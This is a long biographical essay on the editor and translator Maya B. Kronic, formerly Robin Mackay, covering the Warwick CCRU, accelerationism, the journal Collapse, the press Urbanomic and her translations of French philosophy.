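# Maya B. Kronic (formerly Robin Mackay): from Warwick philosophy and the CCRU to the publisher Urbanomic

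## Warwick in the 1990s: Nick Land, Sadie Plant and the CCRU

Maya B. Kronic is a British philosopher, editor and translator. In 2006 she founded the journal Collapse and the publisher Urbanomic, which have brought English-language readers a good deal of recent French philosophy and much of the writing known as accelerationism. Until the early 2020s she published as Robin Mackay, and most of her older work still carries that name.

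The new name came with a gender transition, which she has written about. She told Alexander Iadarola in *Is Accelerationism the Same Thing As Falling in Love?* (2025) that much of *Cute Accelerationism*, her 2024 book with the theorist Amy Ireland, began as an attempt to describe that experience to herself. Existing accounts of transition seemed to her to hide a moral lesson or a fixed identity.

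Kronic's job title varies between sources. Older biographies list her as director of Urbanomic. The most recent dated description, in the note to Iadarola's interview in the art magazine Spike in January 2025, is Head of Research and Development, and the bookseller LoveReading uses the same title. The undated biography on her own website describes her as the press's founder-editor, and in another undated version of that biography she "works as an editor" there. These descriptions are consistent with her having started the press and still editing for it, but they leave open whether she is still a director in the company-law sense.

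### The department and the unit

The University of Warwick, on the edge of Coventry, had one of the few British philosophy departments where a student in the early 1990s could spend years studying recent French and German thought. According to a biography for the conference Incredible Machines, Nick Land (born 1962) lectured there in continental philosophy from 1987 to 1999. But Kronic and the philosopher Ray Brassier date his resignation to 1998 in their introduction to *Fanged Noumena* (2011), a collection of his writings that they edited. They describe him as having a settled contempt for academic habits. Sadie Plant, a feminist writer on technology, is best known for *Zeros + Ones* (1997), a book about women and computing.

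Few documents cover Kronic's time as a student. A blogger at Torpedo the Ark, who was working on a doctorate at Warwick in those years, places her and Brassier among the department's graduate students. This is a recollection, and the biographies on Kronic's website list no degrees.

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) grew up around Plant and Land. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* describes it as little more than a piece of paper on a door, with no large grant or institutional status. The same article says Plant set it up in 1993. That looks too early, since 421's *Nick Land* dates the group's formation to around 1995, and Mars Review of Books also places Land's part in founding it in the mid-1990s. After Plant left academic life, Land led what remained of the group.

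Kronic calls the CCRU an "official nonentity", though a productive one, in *Mark Fisher, 1968–2017* (2017), a eulogy for her friend that she published under the Mackay byline. Fisher, who later wrote *Capitalist Realism* and became one of Britain's most widely read cultural critics, was also at Warwick in the 1990s, and she credits him with a large part in getting the CCRU going.

Sources describe Kronic's connection to the CCRU differently. The preface to *Okkultes Denken*, a German edition of Land published by Matthes & Seitz Berlin, lists her among the people who belonged to it, alongside Plant, the novelist Hari Kunzru and the artist Jake Chapman. An editorial aside in Iadarola's interview includes her in the collective, but the biographical note at the end describes her as "involved with" it. Kronic's own account suggests some distance. In the eulogy, she describes Fisher immersing himself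 in the unit's collective work, and she writes about the results as someone who still finds them compelling. The unit's website carries one essay that she and Fisher signed with their own names, beside others signed only "Ccru". On this evidence she was certainly a contributor and part of the circle. Calling her a member isn't wrong, but the group had no official existence and kept no membership list that could confirm it.

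### Capitalism, cyberpunk and jungle

The group took its account of capitalism from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, whose *Anti-Oedipus* appeared in 1972. They argue that every society has to channel the people, goods, money and desire that move through it. Older societies do this with codes, fixed rules about what a thing means and who may have it. For example, a field might belong to a family and a trade to a guild. Capitalism dissolves such rules, so the peasant leaves the field to sell labour by the hour, and the field itself goes up for sale. Deleuze and Guattari call the breaking of the old rules decoding, and the cutting of ties to a place or function deterritorialization. But capitalism also ties things down again, using the state, the family or any other old form available, and they call this reterritorialization.

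In a passage reproduced in *Futurism*, Neon Vagabond's online collection of annotated extracts, Deleuze and Guattari ask whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or go further in the market's own direction. They suggest that decoding has perhaps not gone far enough, and that the revolutionary should "accelerate the process". Accelerationism is the family of views that descends from this suggestion. Its adherents hold that people should push further, or redirect, the transforming forces that capitalism and technology release, rather than resist them. Iadarola writes that the word became popular only around 2010, so the Warwick texts are accelerationist mostly in hindsight.

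Land has explained the idea through feedback, the central concept of cybernetics. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature by correcting any drift. This is negative feedback, which Land identifies with territorialization. Deterritorialization is positive feedback, in which each change drives the next and the system moves further and further from its starting point. If capitalism works this way, then whatever slows it down, such as a union, a welfare state or a settled sense of self, looks like negative feedback.

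Kronic reads the same authors but puts more weight on how capitalism ties things down. She told Iadarola that ambivalence is at the heart of their understanding of capitalism. In their view, capitalism does free matter from old codes and let it enter new combinations, but it also locks everything into new codes. Most later quarrels among accelerationists are about how much of this locking-down is essential to capitalism and how much is mere friction.

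The group took its images from cyberpunk, the science fiction of computer networks and decaying cities. Matthew d'Ancona, writing in The New World, lists *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* among the group's obsessions, along with H. P. Lovecraft, number codes, raves and amphetamines. It also took a model of time from *The Terminator*, in which machines that rule the future send an agent back to secure their own existence. The Warwick writers liked to treat capitalism in the same way, as something in the future that assembles itself out of the present.

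The CCRU used the word "hyperstition" for a fiction that helps to make itself real. In a bank run, for example, a rumour that the bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The CCRU wanted to produce this effect deliberately, with stories. It published an interview with an invented professor, tales of a Cthulhu Club inspired by Lovecraft, and a number diagram called the Numogram, which had its own demons. In the eulogy, Kronic defines hyperstition as cultural processes that make themselves real, and adds that the CCRU was itself one or several of them. She has a point, since a group with a paper sign on its door is now the subject of a literature. She also calls the demonology a masterpiece of "pulp theology", in which the human mind is only a switching station for currents passing through it.

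The Warwick circle also treated jungle music as a way of doing philosophy. Jungle came out of British raves in the early 1990s, when producers cut drum breaks from old funk records into fragments, sped them up and reassembled them over bass lines from reggae. Kronic said in the Spike interview that sound is unusually plastic, so a listener could feel in it the decoding that would later reach the rest of life. The records seemed too fast for the mind to keep up with, and it was hard to tell whether people or machines were playing.

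Her own activities in these years were similar. She wrote, and in 1995–96 she and Robert O'Toole edited ***collapse, a forerunner of the journal she started a decade later under nearly the same name. At Virtual Futures 96, one of the conferences on technology and theory that Warwick hosted, she played records during Land's session.

### "Pomophobia" and "Wildstyle"

In *Pomophobia* (1996), Fisher and Mackay attacked postmodernism, or at least the popular kind, the culture of irony, revival and quotation. The CCRU published the essay in the first batch of its series Abstract Culture, alongside Land's "Meltdown". Kronic now describes it on her website as a tirade, which it is, though it also contains an argument.

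The opening scene is an art event in London. Film of Stalin's funeral plays on the walls, and Donna Summer's "I Feel Love" accompanies readings from the philosopher Theodor Adorno. People carefully act as if they were enjoying themselves. Fisher and Kronic blame the "automonitor", their name for the habit of checking what a gesture would mean before making it. People with this habit see every gesture as a quotation, so they either perform it ironically or give up. The saddest example they give is Kurt Cobain, who knew that nothing suited MTV better than a protest against MTV, and that knowing this didn't free him.

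Fisher and Kronic trace the condition back to Nietzsche's warning that an age overloaded with history turns ironic and then cynical. They call the end state "transcendental miserabilism". In Kant's philosophy, the transcendental concerns the conditions that make any experience possible, so the term describes a misery that has become part of those conditions, where nothing can be done and nothing ever could have been. They see Britpop and academic theory as symptoms, the latter for its endless rumination on what it has supposedly left behind, and they make rude jokes about the pun-and-colon titles of conference papers.

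Fisher and Kronic set "synthetic culture" against all this, by which they mean hip hop, jungle and video games, which work on the body before anyone has time to ask what they signify. They anticipate the objection that sampling is itself quotation, which would make jungle the most postmodern music there is. They reply that a found object in a gallery depends on its past, since the viewer has to recognise it and feel the poignancy, whereas a drum break in a jungle track is a working part. The producer stretches it, reverses it and fits it to other parts, and what counts is what the resulting machine does to a dancer. They call the sample's role "machinic" and not merely citational. They draw on *Anti-Oedipus*, where decoding a thing can mean destroying its code as well as understanding it, to argue that a junglist decodes a reference by breaking it up, while a postmodernist does so by recognising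 it.

It's a good distinction, and it explains why a collage can be tired while a track built from scraps can sound new. But it may not hold over time. A break that listeners have heard in a thousand tracks turns into a reference again, and the same can happen to a whole genre. In a later text, among the extracts that Neon Vagabond collects, Fisher granted that jungle had dated, but he insisted that no newer futurism had overtaken it. The future as such had given way to looking back, which means the automonitor had become dominant, at least for a while.

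The essay is also less enthusiastic about capitalism than the pieces published alongside it in Abstract Culture might suggest. Fisher and Kronic write that capitalism both reaffirms redundant cultural forms and scraps them. This is Deleuze and Guattari's two-sided view, and in the same later text Fisher used it to criticize Land, who in his opinion had kept the idea that capitalism dissolves things but lost the idea that it also ties them down again. Land later used the 1996 phrase against the anti-capitalist left in his "Critique of Transcendental Miserablism".

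"Capitalism and Schizophrenia: Wildstyle in Full Effect" followed in 1997. The first half of the title is the joint title of Deleuze and Guattari's two big books, and wildstyle is a kind of graffiti whose letters interlock until outsiders can't read them. Kronic summarizes the paper as "delirious junglist schizoanalysis". Schizoanalysis, Deleuze and Guattari's replacement for psychoanalysis, examines what desire connects to and produces rather than what it secretly means. As in "Pomophobia", Kronic prefers function to meaning, here with graffiti and bass as the material. She returned to the period in 2021 with "93–97 Rewind", a piece on jungle and Coventry.

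### Land and Fisher in retrospect

Her fullest account of Land is "Nick Land: An Experiment in Inhumanism", a 2012 memoir from Divus, the Prague publisher of the magazine Umělec. Kronic means the title literally, and presents Land as a man running an experiment with himself as part of the apparatus.

Land's problem goes back to Kant, who argued that people know things only as their own minds arrange them, never as they are in themselves. Most philosophers since have worked within this limit, but Land wanted to escape it. FoAM's *nick land*, a page of working notes, reproduces a passage in which Kronic explains that he was looking for a "signal" from outside that would not turn out to be humanity's reflection of itself. He called whatever kept producing this reflection the Human Security System. Critique of philosophical texts could not get past it, because critique goes on forever and stays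 within texts. So the search began as an experiment with writing and then, she says, went beyond writing, abandoning any regard for accepted method.

The effect shows in Land's writing. The former doctoral student at Torpedo the Ark describes his texts going from complex but fairly standard philosophy to something almost impossible to read by the late 1990s. His reading of other philosophers changed in the same spirit. Triple Ampersand (2019) quotes Kronic's judgement that Land offers a "disturbing" distillation, in support of the view that Land used Deleuze more as an empiricist, a philosopher of experience, than as a theorist of desire. That would explain the experiment, since an empiricist who wants to know what lies beyond the human has to experience it.

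Investigators use method to tell signal from noise, so someone who gives it up in order to hear the outside can no longer know whether the outside is what he heard. The memoir follows Land into a breakdown, and Neon Vagabond sums it up as the story of a collapse that kept producing interesting theory almost to the end. Land would not defend the work afterwards. In the memoir, as Pelotas Rios (2025) quotes it in *Nick Land for A Queer Accelerationism!*, he consigns those texts to "another life" and to "the bear hug of the undead God Amphetamine". The experiment failed by its own standard, because Land had set out to dissolve the person and there was still a person at the end to disown the results.

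In Verso's *On Nick Land* (2017), the media theorist McKenzie Wark is suspicious of an intellectual culture that attends only to people who succeed in universities. Wark finds Land worth studying partly because he left academia for the precarious writing life that many authors now take for granted. Pelotas Rios goes further and argues that Land's disowned texts hold the image of a queer future which his later work abandoned. Kronic edited *Fanged Noumena*, so she evidently thought the texts worth saving too. But she rejects the pose, and in the interview with Iadarola she describes the "classic" accelerationist future as somewhat macho and martial, one in which everybody has to turn grim and cold to side with the machines.

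Her eulogy for Fisher, which Kronic lists on her site as "The Punk in the Museum", is useful to read alongside the memoir. Like Land, Fisher attacked the idea of the individual, but he turned to other people instead of seeking a way out of the human altogether. He wrote for years about his own depression, and she recalls that he always asked what was wrong with a world that produced such closed-off and suffering people, rather than what was wrong with him. He thought he could heal only by helping to build a collective able to break out of that world. Kronic believes he was right that private feeling flows from social and economic forces, but she also sees that this belief harmed him by making his recovery depend on the world's.

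She tells a story about a conference to show what he was like. The organisers had unexpectedly accepted their abstract, and after a long train journey she and Fisher started writing the paper the morning before the event. Their panic turned into a sleepless, hysterical fluency. Puns and concepts came faster than they could write them down, and Fisher's self-doubt disappeared while it lasted. When they delivered the paper, "everyone hated it." Afterwards they crept into the reception, in a grand Victorian museum, and giggled in the corners at the professors' voices and the trays of canapés before running away.

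## Founding Urbanomic and editing Collapse

Kronic set up Urbanomic in 2006 to publish Collapse, which she called a "journal of philosophical research and development". She printed the first volume that year.

Her fullest account of the journal is *Collapse* (2011), a talk she gave under the name Mackay at a seminar on art publishing in Seville. She told the other speakers that she was the amateur among them, that the press had become semi-professional by a happy accident, and that she had worked out most of her editorial method after the fact.

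### The complaint against academic journals

The talk starts with the complaint that philosophers have withdrawn into departments where rival schools won't talk to each other, while physicists and cosmologists now answer the old questions about the universe, biologists and cognitive scientists have the best accounts of life and mind, and artists have taken over much of what is left. Kronic thought universities made this worse by measuring research output, since people under constant pressure to publish are unlikely to question the assumptions their grants rest on. For a while she considered dropping the word "philosophy" and calling Collapse a journal of "fundamental research", but she decided the word was worth defending.

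She saw the same faults in academic journals. Each one marks out a field and accepts only what fits inside it, so the contributors already know one another and readers know roughly what they will get. An author submits a paper, gets it back with comments and resubmits it, and by the time it appears, perhaps a year later, peer review has flattened everything in the issue to the same level. Journals also print conclusions, whereas Kronic wanted to show research by philosophers, artists, architects and scientists while it was still in progress. She took the phrase "research and development" from industry to make this point, and to provoke what she called the intellectual industry.

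This is a little unfair to peer review, which flattens papers partly by removing mistakes. Collapse had no comparable check. It never had an open call for papers, and Kronic described it as her own work, made out of other people's, although she increasingly shared the editing. When someone asked her, rather dismissively, whether she just published her friends, she replied that, on the contrary, she had met some of her most valued friends through the journal. That can't be true of every contributor, because the first volume included an essay by Nick Land, and Sequence Press' *Collapse Volume I* (2012) lists Ray Brassier as an associate editor. A better defence is that she published writers whom other journals would probably have rejected because they fitted no discipline. She was especially proud of having introduced Reza Negarestani, an Iranian philosopher, and Quentin Meillassoux, a French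 one. By 2011 more respectable journals were inviting both of them to contribute.

### How a volume fits together

Kronic modelled the journal on the "annuals" that British children used to get for Christmas, fat books of cartoons, puzzles and stories. As a child, she would skip pages so that she could discover them later. She wanted to edit a philosophy book like that, one that seemed too full to finish. But she disliked the cabinet of curiosities, where the objects have nothing in common except their oddness, so she needed some way to connect the contents.

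Each volume of Collapse had a theme, which Kronic treated as broadly as she could and allowed to drift during the editing. She relied on long interviews. She usually went into the first session knowing nothing about the subject, transcribed the conversation, and returned with better questions. She also practised "forced collaboration", an idea she got from the artists Jake and Dinos Chapman, who rarely drew in the same room. Jake would leave a drawing behind, and Dinos would scribble on it the next day. Similarly, most contributors to Collapse knew nothing of each other and saw what Kronic had put beside their work only once the volume was finished.

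Each piece in Collapse overlaps with at least one other, whereas an ordinary journal gets its unity from its field. Two pieces in Collapse can therefore have nothing in common and still belong together if others connect them. Kronic's main example of this was Collapse II, from March 2007.

That volume centers on a problem for philosophers who accept Kant's limit on knowledge and so can speak only of the world as it appears to us. Cosmologists say that the universe existed for billions of years before anyone was there to notice it, and it's hard to see what these philosophers can make of that time. Meillassoux calls the material evidence of it the "arche-fossil". He tried to get past Kant by argument, whereas Land had used experiment.

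Meillassoux's essay in the volume, "Potentiality and Virtuality", returns to David Hume's question of how anyone can know that the same causes will go on having the same effects. Meillassoux answers that nothing guarantees it. In *News from the Collapse crew* (2007), her announcement of the volume, Kronic summarizes his view as the "absolute contingency" of natural laws. The laws hold for no reason and could change at any moment. On this view, things obey laws in time, but time can also do away with those laws. The obvious objection is that such laws should have broken down by now. Meillassoux replies that the objection depends on calculating odds, which requires a complete set of possible cases, and he argues that no such set exists.

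Roberto Trotta, the next link, was an Oxford cosmologist searching for dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. Kronic already had some of the philosophers' essays when she interviewed him, and she worked their concerns into her questions. They talked for four or five hours, and the interview runs to 80 pages. Trotta studies the same universe without observers that troubles Meillassoux, but he can do so only through instruments, statistics and theoretical models, so what it means to say that something is out there is a practical question for him as well as a philosophical one.

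Negarestani argues that the God of Islam lies outside all relation to the world and that nobody can picture or describe him. On this view, apocalypse in Islam is immediate and continual, whereas Christians place it at the end of history. Kronic thought this was very similar to Meillassoux's idea of time. Kristen Alvanson's photographs and diagrams of Middle Eastern graveyards connect with Negarestani's argument because Islamic thought affects how people there build graves.

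Of the three steps, the one between Trotta and Meillassoux is the strongest, because Kronic put a philosopher's problem to a scientist who was free to tell her that it wasn't a problem. The one between Meillassoux and Negarestani is only a resemblance. Meillassoux is reasoning about laws of nature while Negarestani is interpreting a theology, and the similarity between their pictures of time is not evidence for either one.

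The overlap rule is also weaker than it sounds. If each piece has to overlap with only one other, a volume could split into separate pairs unless the editor prevents it. Kronic used the introduction to trace connections through the whole volume, and she said that writing it was always a way of discovering what had happened during the editing, though a sceptic could say that anyone who writes such an introduction will find connections. Some readers did draw on the mixture. The composer Florian Hecker, for example, wrote a piece called "Dark Energy" after reading the Trotta interview.

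### The eight volumes

| Volume | Date | Theme | Some of the contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2006 | Numerical materialism | Interviews with Alain Badiou and Nick Bostrom; Negarestani on a mathematical model of terrorism |
| II | March 2007 | Speculative realism | Meillassoux, Trotta, Negarestani and Alvanson; an interview with Paul Churchland |
| III | October 2007 | Unknown Deleuze | Two previously untranslated texts by Deleuze; the Goldsmiths workshop |
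| IV | May 2008 | Concept horror | Thomas Ligotti, China Miéville, poems by Michel Houellebecq |
| V | 2009 | The Copernican imperative | An interview with Thomas Metzinger; paintings by Nigel Cooke |
| VI | 2010 | Geo/philosophy | Eyal Weizman on architecture and the occupation of Palestine; ecologists at Microsoft |
| VII | 2011 | Culinary materialism | A chef, a synaesthete and a student of postmodern warfare |
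| VIII | December 2014 | Gambling and risk | Jean Cavaillès's 1940 survey of probability theory |

Kronic meant the cookery volume as a provocation. She felt that philosophers were expected to make everything political at once, so she chose the most domestic and inoffensive subject she could find. According to the introduction to *Collapse VIII*, the latest volume, the editors recruited gamblers as well as philosophers because gamblers know from experience what mastering chance involves. Urbanomic has announced a ninth volume, *Logic of Scents*, but has given no date.

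In Seville, Kronic mentioned an interview in the first volume with a philosopher who tries to calculate the probabilities of planetary disaster. The philosopher was Nick Bostrom, then the director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and later the author of *Superintelligence*. In the 34-page *Existential Risk (Interview)*, Bostrom discusses his institute's research on existential risks, or threats to humanity as a whole. The research ranged from natural catastrophes to biotechnical modification and the emergence of nonhuman intelligences. The journal's introduction to the interview presents the institute as surprising, because such a traditional university housed it and because its director had started out in analytic philosophy. In *collapse journal* (2006), a blogger called the volume a masterpiece but was unconvinced by Bostrom and more impressed by the mathematician Gregory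 Chaitin. Urbanomic returned to the subject in 2020 with *X-Risk*, Thomas Moynihan's history of how people came to think about human extinction.

The horror volume, *Collapse IV* (2008), has the clearest idea behind it. Scientists tell people that they are chance arrangements of particles, and people agree and carry on as before. In her introduction, Kronic proposed to make such ideas less comfortable with the help of horror writers, who know how to make a reader feel them. James Trafford, then a postgraduate, compared the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that there is no such thing as a self, with the stories of Thomas Ligotti, whose characters live through that discovery. Ligotti contributed an essay in philosophical pessimism, which Kronic paired with Oleg Kulik's photographs of dead monkeys. She said the combination was more than the sum of its parts. That may well be true of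 the experience, since the photographs can make Ligotti's pessimism harder to shake off, but they are not evidence that it is correct.

Outside assessments were fairly kind. Gerald Aiken, reviewing *Collapse VI* in *Society and Space*, admitted he had feared that such an all-embracing project would collapse under its own ambition, but wrote that the editors had largely allayed this fear. He found the volume dense but not impenetrable for a curious outsider. He attributed its coherence partly to a 1798 text by the German philosopher F. W. J. Schelling, from which much of the newer material seemed to him to develop. He also pointed out that one essay used spice as a metaphor without intending the associations with trade and empire that the word still has for Western readers, which a referee might have caught before publication. Hari Kunzru included *Collapse* in a guide to the artistic underground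 for the BBC in 2008, but he is less of an outside judge because he appears on one list of the CCRU's members.

### Speculative realism

Collapse owes much of its reputation to an appendix, the transcript of a one-day workshop called "Speculative Realism" that it co-sponsored at Goldsmiths, University of London. Brassier, Meillassoux, Iain Hamilton Grant and Graham Harman spoke there on 27 April 2007. Kronic mistakenly dated the workshop to February when she spoke in Seville. Fisher's k-punk post *Don't Miss…* (2007), published at the end of March, advertised it for Friday 27 April, and Urbanomic's page for the transcript has the same date.

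The four speakers all wanted to discuss the world apart from human thought, which most continental philosophers had ruled out, but their approaches differed. Harman, for example, proposed a metaphysics of objects in which human experience has no special place, while Meillassoux started from the contingency of natural laws. The notice on Fisher's blog calls speculative realism an "umbrella term", and the text accompanying the transcript, Brassier, Grant and colleagues' *Speculative Realism*, disclaims any new "doctrine" or "school".

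Kronic had published Collapse II the month before, with essays by three of the four, and her announcement of it mentions the prospects for "a revival of speculative realism". For the third volume she had the whole workshop transcribed. *Collapse – Volume III* (2011), a blog's copy of the advance notice, describes the transcript as an annex to volume II, because the new volume was mainly about Deleuze. People who had not been at Goldsmiths could now read the discussion, and they argued about it mostly on blogs. According to Kronic, the blogs spread the movement, which brought readers to the journal. Artists and people in geography, ecology, physics and feminism took an interest.

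This is an editor's account of her own journal's success, but outside sources support it. Aiken calls Collapse the flagship journal of speculative realism, and Progressive Geographies' *Urbanomic* (2010) announces an event at Tate Britain that September on what the philosophy meant for contemporary art. The journal's share of the credit is harder to measure, since the four philosophers also had books of their own. The name "speculative realism" probably helped a great deal. Alberto Toscano, who chaired the workshop, had criticized philosophers who identify themselves as followers of some great name and had called for philosophy in one's own name, but the label gave people something new to follow.

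Urbanomic did not protect the movement from criticism. In 2014 it published Peter Wolfendale's *Object-Oriented Philosophy*, a book-length attack on Harman.

### Money, premises and books

In 2011 Kronic was printing 1,000 copies of each volume of the journal and selling them almost entirely through her website, with a few sold through bookshops such as those at Tate Modern and the Institute of Contemporary Arts in London. Of the 1,000 copies of Collapse IV, 950 were numbered and for sale at £9.99 each, so they could bring in about £9,500 at most, before postage and the bookshops' share. The journal had no funding, and Kronic said that sales now covered the cost of the next printing but not the work, which remained a "labour of love". She did almost everything herself, including the design and typography, which she had learnt as she went along.

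Once a volume sold out, she put it online as a free PDF. An electronic version of Collapse IV came out in 2009, a year after the printed one, and by August 2010 all of Collapse I was free to download, according to Progressive Geographies. But she refused to make Collapse an online journal. She argued that printing and binding texts together means publicly committing to the claim that they belong together. Many readers evidently preferred print too, since they kept hoping for reprints of volumes they could download for free. Urbanomic reissued the early volumes in December 2012.

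Kronic called her approach "surcapitalism", by analogy with surrealism. She wanted to use branding, marketing and networks to produce joy in thinking rather than profit. Scarcity was part of the appeal, and she acknowledged that the numbered copies had "a kind of fetish value". In a later passage in Urbanomic's *Announcing K-Pulp Switch* (2021), she says that the press is about mass-producing paperbacks rather than precious art objects for the coffee table.

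The press started in Oxford and had moved to Falmouth, in Cornwall, by May 2008, when *Collapse IV* appeared with the address of the Old Lemonade Factory in Windsor Quarry. Land's *Fanged Noumena* (2011) has the same address. Urbanomic now describes itself only as "based in the UK", so its current town is unclear.

Urbanomic became a book publisher with help from the Miguel Abreu Gallery in New York. In December 2010, Urbanomic's *New Publications* (2010) announced an alliance with Sequence Press, the gallery's new imprint, to publish translations and improve distribution in the United States. MIT Press has since become involved in distribution too. Penguin Australia's *Collapse, Volume 2* (2007) lists the volume under the imprint MIT Press Academic, but the date given is that of original publication, so it doesn't show when the arrangement began.

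Urbanomic also started other series alongside its joint list with Sequence. Mono is for new philosophy, such as Yuk Hui's *The Question Concerning Technology in China*. Redactions documents the press's events and projects. Its title *The Medium of Contingency* came out of a discussion of chance in art and financial markets, held at a London gallery in January 2011 between Kronic, Negarestani and Elie Ayache, who wrote *The Blank Swan*. K-Pulp mixes theory with fiction. K-Pulp Switch, announced in 2021, prints two short texts back to back and upside down to each other, like the cheap Ace Doubles of the 1950s and 60s. Contributors have to keep to about 20,000 words and use few or no footnotes.

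Urbanomic's output is still that of a small press. It announced three Switch volumes for autumn 2022, but the first came out in December 2023, and its summer 2026 catalogue lists no other as published. Inigo Wilkins's *Irreversible Noise*, which the press was previewing in early 2022, was still forthcoming in that catalogue. The newest published books in it are *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a collection on artificial intelligence in China from September 2025, and Wolfendale's *The Revenge of Reason*, from October 2025. The press had scheduled two books for autumn 2026, *CCRU Recursed 2005–1995* and *The Phenoumenodelic Ark*, which Kronic edited with the French philosopher Jean-Christophe Goddard.

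## Translating French philosophy and working with artists

Kronic was a translator before she was a publisher. Her draft English version of Alain Badiou's *Number and Numbers* is dated 12 September 2005, the year before the first volume of *Collapse* appeared. Polity published the finished translation in 2008. Urbanomic and Sequence Press jointly published her translations of François Laruelle's *The Concept of Non-Photography* in 2011 and Quentin Meillassoux's *The Number and the Siren* in 2012. Bloomsbury published her translation of Laruelle's *Anti-Badiou* in 2013, and Rowman & Littlefield International published her translation of Éric Alliez's *The Brain-Eye* in 2016. Urbanomic's author page, *Robin Mackay*, also credits her with translating Alliez's *Undoing the Image*, which Urbanomic published.

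She has since translated François J. Bonnet's *After Death* (2020) with Amy Ireland, and Jean Cavaillès's *On Logic and the Theory of Science* (2021) with Knox Peden, both for Urbanomic. She advertises on her website that she takes commissions, so she does not necessarily share the views in every book she translates. But three of the books deal with subjects that also concerned her in other work.

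### Badiou on number

Badiou thinks that Number is a form of being that exists whether or not we count. Counting is only one use of it, and "the numbers that we manipulate are only a tiny deduction" from it.

He starts from set theory, the mathematics of collections. The empty set, which has no members, serves as 0. The set whose only member is 0 serves as 1, the set containing 0 and 1 serves as 2, and so on, so that each number is the set of all the numbers before it. The set of all these finite numbers is the first infinite number, ω, which is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Mathematicians call all of these numbers ordinals.

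Kadvany (2008), in *Number and Numbers*, a review of the translation, explains why Badiou wants more than the ordinals. Nothing lies between ω and ω + 1, and no ordinal is half of ω, so the ordinals look little like the continuous line of ordinary numbers. Badiou therefore turns to the surreal numbers, which the mathematician John Conway invented in the 1970s while studying games. In Badiou's version, whole numbers, fractions and infinities are all Numbers, and each Number is an ordinal together with a selection of its members. The ordinal 2, for example, has the members 0 and 1. Selecting both gives 2, selecting only 0 gives ½, selecting only 1 gives −½, and selecting neither gives −2. With infinite ordinals, the same method gives π, half of ω, the square root of ω, and quantities smaller than any fraction.

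Badiou wanted an alternative to philosophers who treat everything, mathematics included, as an effect of language. This aim probably appealed to Kronic, who had watched Land look for a way to take philosophy beyond texts and was about to start a journal that published philosophers alongside scientists.

Kadvany admires the consistency of Badiou's vision but doubts that he has escaped language. Set theory is written in formal logic, and Conway's numbers come from rules, so somebody is still constructing things with symbols. A realist can reply that writing a rule for finding something doesn't bring it into existence. Kadvany's other objection is harder to answer. Badiou assumes that science needs the full real number line and the infinite sets behind it. The logician Solomon Feferman argued that science needs very little set theory, and perhaps no completed infinity. Badiou could say that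 being extends further than physics requires, but then he needs some other reason to believe in all the Numbers. *Review of Alain Badiou's Number and Numbers* (2009), an unsigned piece in a journal of Žižek studies, partly agrees with Kadvany, arguing that Badiou says much more about what Number isn't than about why it exists.

In the book, Badiou also makes the political complaint that people live under the "reign" of number, in which anything of value has to have a figure attached. Kadvany asks whether it is domination to calculate how much concrete a school needs to withstand an earthquake.

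### Laruelle on photography, and on Badiou

Laruelle argues that every philosopher begins by dividing reality in two, for instance into appearance and essence, and then claims the authority to say how the halves fit together. In his view, philosophers find this division in the world because they put it there. He calls his alternative non-philosophy, on the model of non-Euclidean geometry. Geometers who drop one of Euclid's assumptions can still use the rest of his work, and Laruelle similarly drops philosophy's claim to authority over the real and uses what is left as material.

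Photography is a good test because a photograph seems already divided into a thing and its picture. Theorists ask whether the picture is faithful, or whether it is a trace the thing left behind. Laruelle thinks these questions reflect philosophy more than photography. Philosophers have long described knowledge as a kind of image that the light of reason makes visible, and he thinks they read this description into photographs. He proposes to describe the photograph without treating it as a double of anything. A photo of a tree is then a way of appearing in its own right, rather than a weaker version of the tree, and its blur and shadow count for as much as the trunk. He calls this way of thinking about photographs "non-photography", but he is not rejecting photography itself.

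This is a useful correction to critics who see only the subject of a picture. It is less help to a court deciding whether a photograph is genuine, because there only the link between the thing and the picture matters. Ray Brassier, one of Laruelle's first readers in English, has raised a more general doubt about whether all philosophers really begin in the same way. If they don't, Laruelle's account of philosophy is as sweeping as anything he objects to.

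Urbanomic printed the French and English texts of *The Concept of Non-Photography* back to back, a format it later used for K-Pulp Switch. The format suits a book about originals and copies because neither text comes second.

In *Anti-Badiou*, Laruelle attacks Badiou, the philosopher Kronic had translated first. Badiou says that mathematicians, not philosophers, state what being is. Laruelle points out that a philosopher still makes this seemingly modest announcement and decides what it means. He compares the procedure to Maoist re-education, in which philosophy purges itself to return with more authority than before. Kronic has therefore translated both Badiou's case for mathematics and one of the most hostile attacks on it. Similarly, her press, Urbanomic, promoted speculative realism and later published Wolfendale's attack on Harman.

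### Meillassoux counts the words

Stéphane Mallarmé's poem *Un coup de dés jamais n'abolira le hasard* ("A throw of dice will never abolish chance") first appeared in 1897. He scattered its words in different sizes across double pages. In the poem, there has been a storm and perhaps a shipwreck. The Master holds the dice in his fist above the waves and hesitates to throw them. After he sinks, a siren strikes a rock with her tail and a constellation appears. Mallarmé mentions a unique number that could not be any other but never says what it is.

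Meillassoux says that it is 707. He counts 707 words in the poem up to *sacre* ("consecrates") and another seven in the closing maxim. Seven stands for chance and zero for nothingness. Noel-Tod, writing in Chicago Review, lists some other evidence. The poem repeats the phrase *comme si* ("as if"), and *si* is also the seventh note of the scale. Two related sonnets have 70 and 77 words, and a third ends, like the poem, with the Septentrion, a constellation named for its seven stars.

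The count depends on whether a reader takes certain French compounds as one word or two. According to Public Seminar's *The Nothingness That Speaks French* (2014), Meillassoux thinks Mallarmé intended this ambiguity, so that the number would appear in some counts but not others and the poem would hold several outcomes at once, as chance does. Nothing in Mallarmé's other work would lead a scholar to count the words, so the secret could come out only by accident, or never. Meillassoux says that Mallarmé "actually threw such a bottle," whereas other poets had written about messages in bottles.

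It's a lovely idea, but Meillassoux accepts too much as confirmation. An exact count would have confirmed the theory, and he says an inexact one does too. A poem of about seven hundred words is also quite likely to come close to some number made of sevens and zeros. The sonnets are better evidence because their word counts don't depend on the poem, although Meillassoux chose which sonnets to count. The reviewers enjoyed themselves anyway. Noel-Tod was reminded of Stephen Dedalus, Joyce's student with a private theory about Shakespeare, and The New Inquiry titled its review *Quentin Meillassoux and the Crackpot Sublime*. Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Number and the Siren by Quentin Meillassoux* withholds the number as a spoiler.

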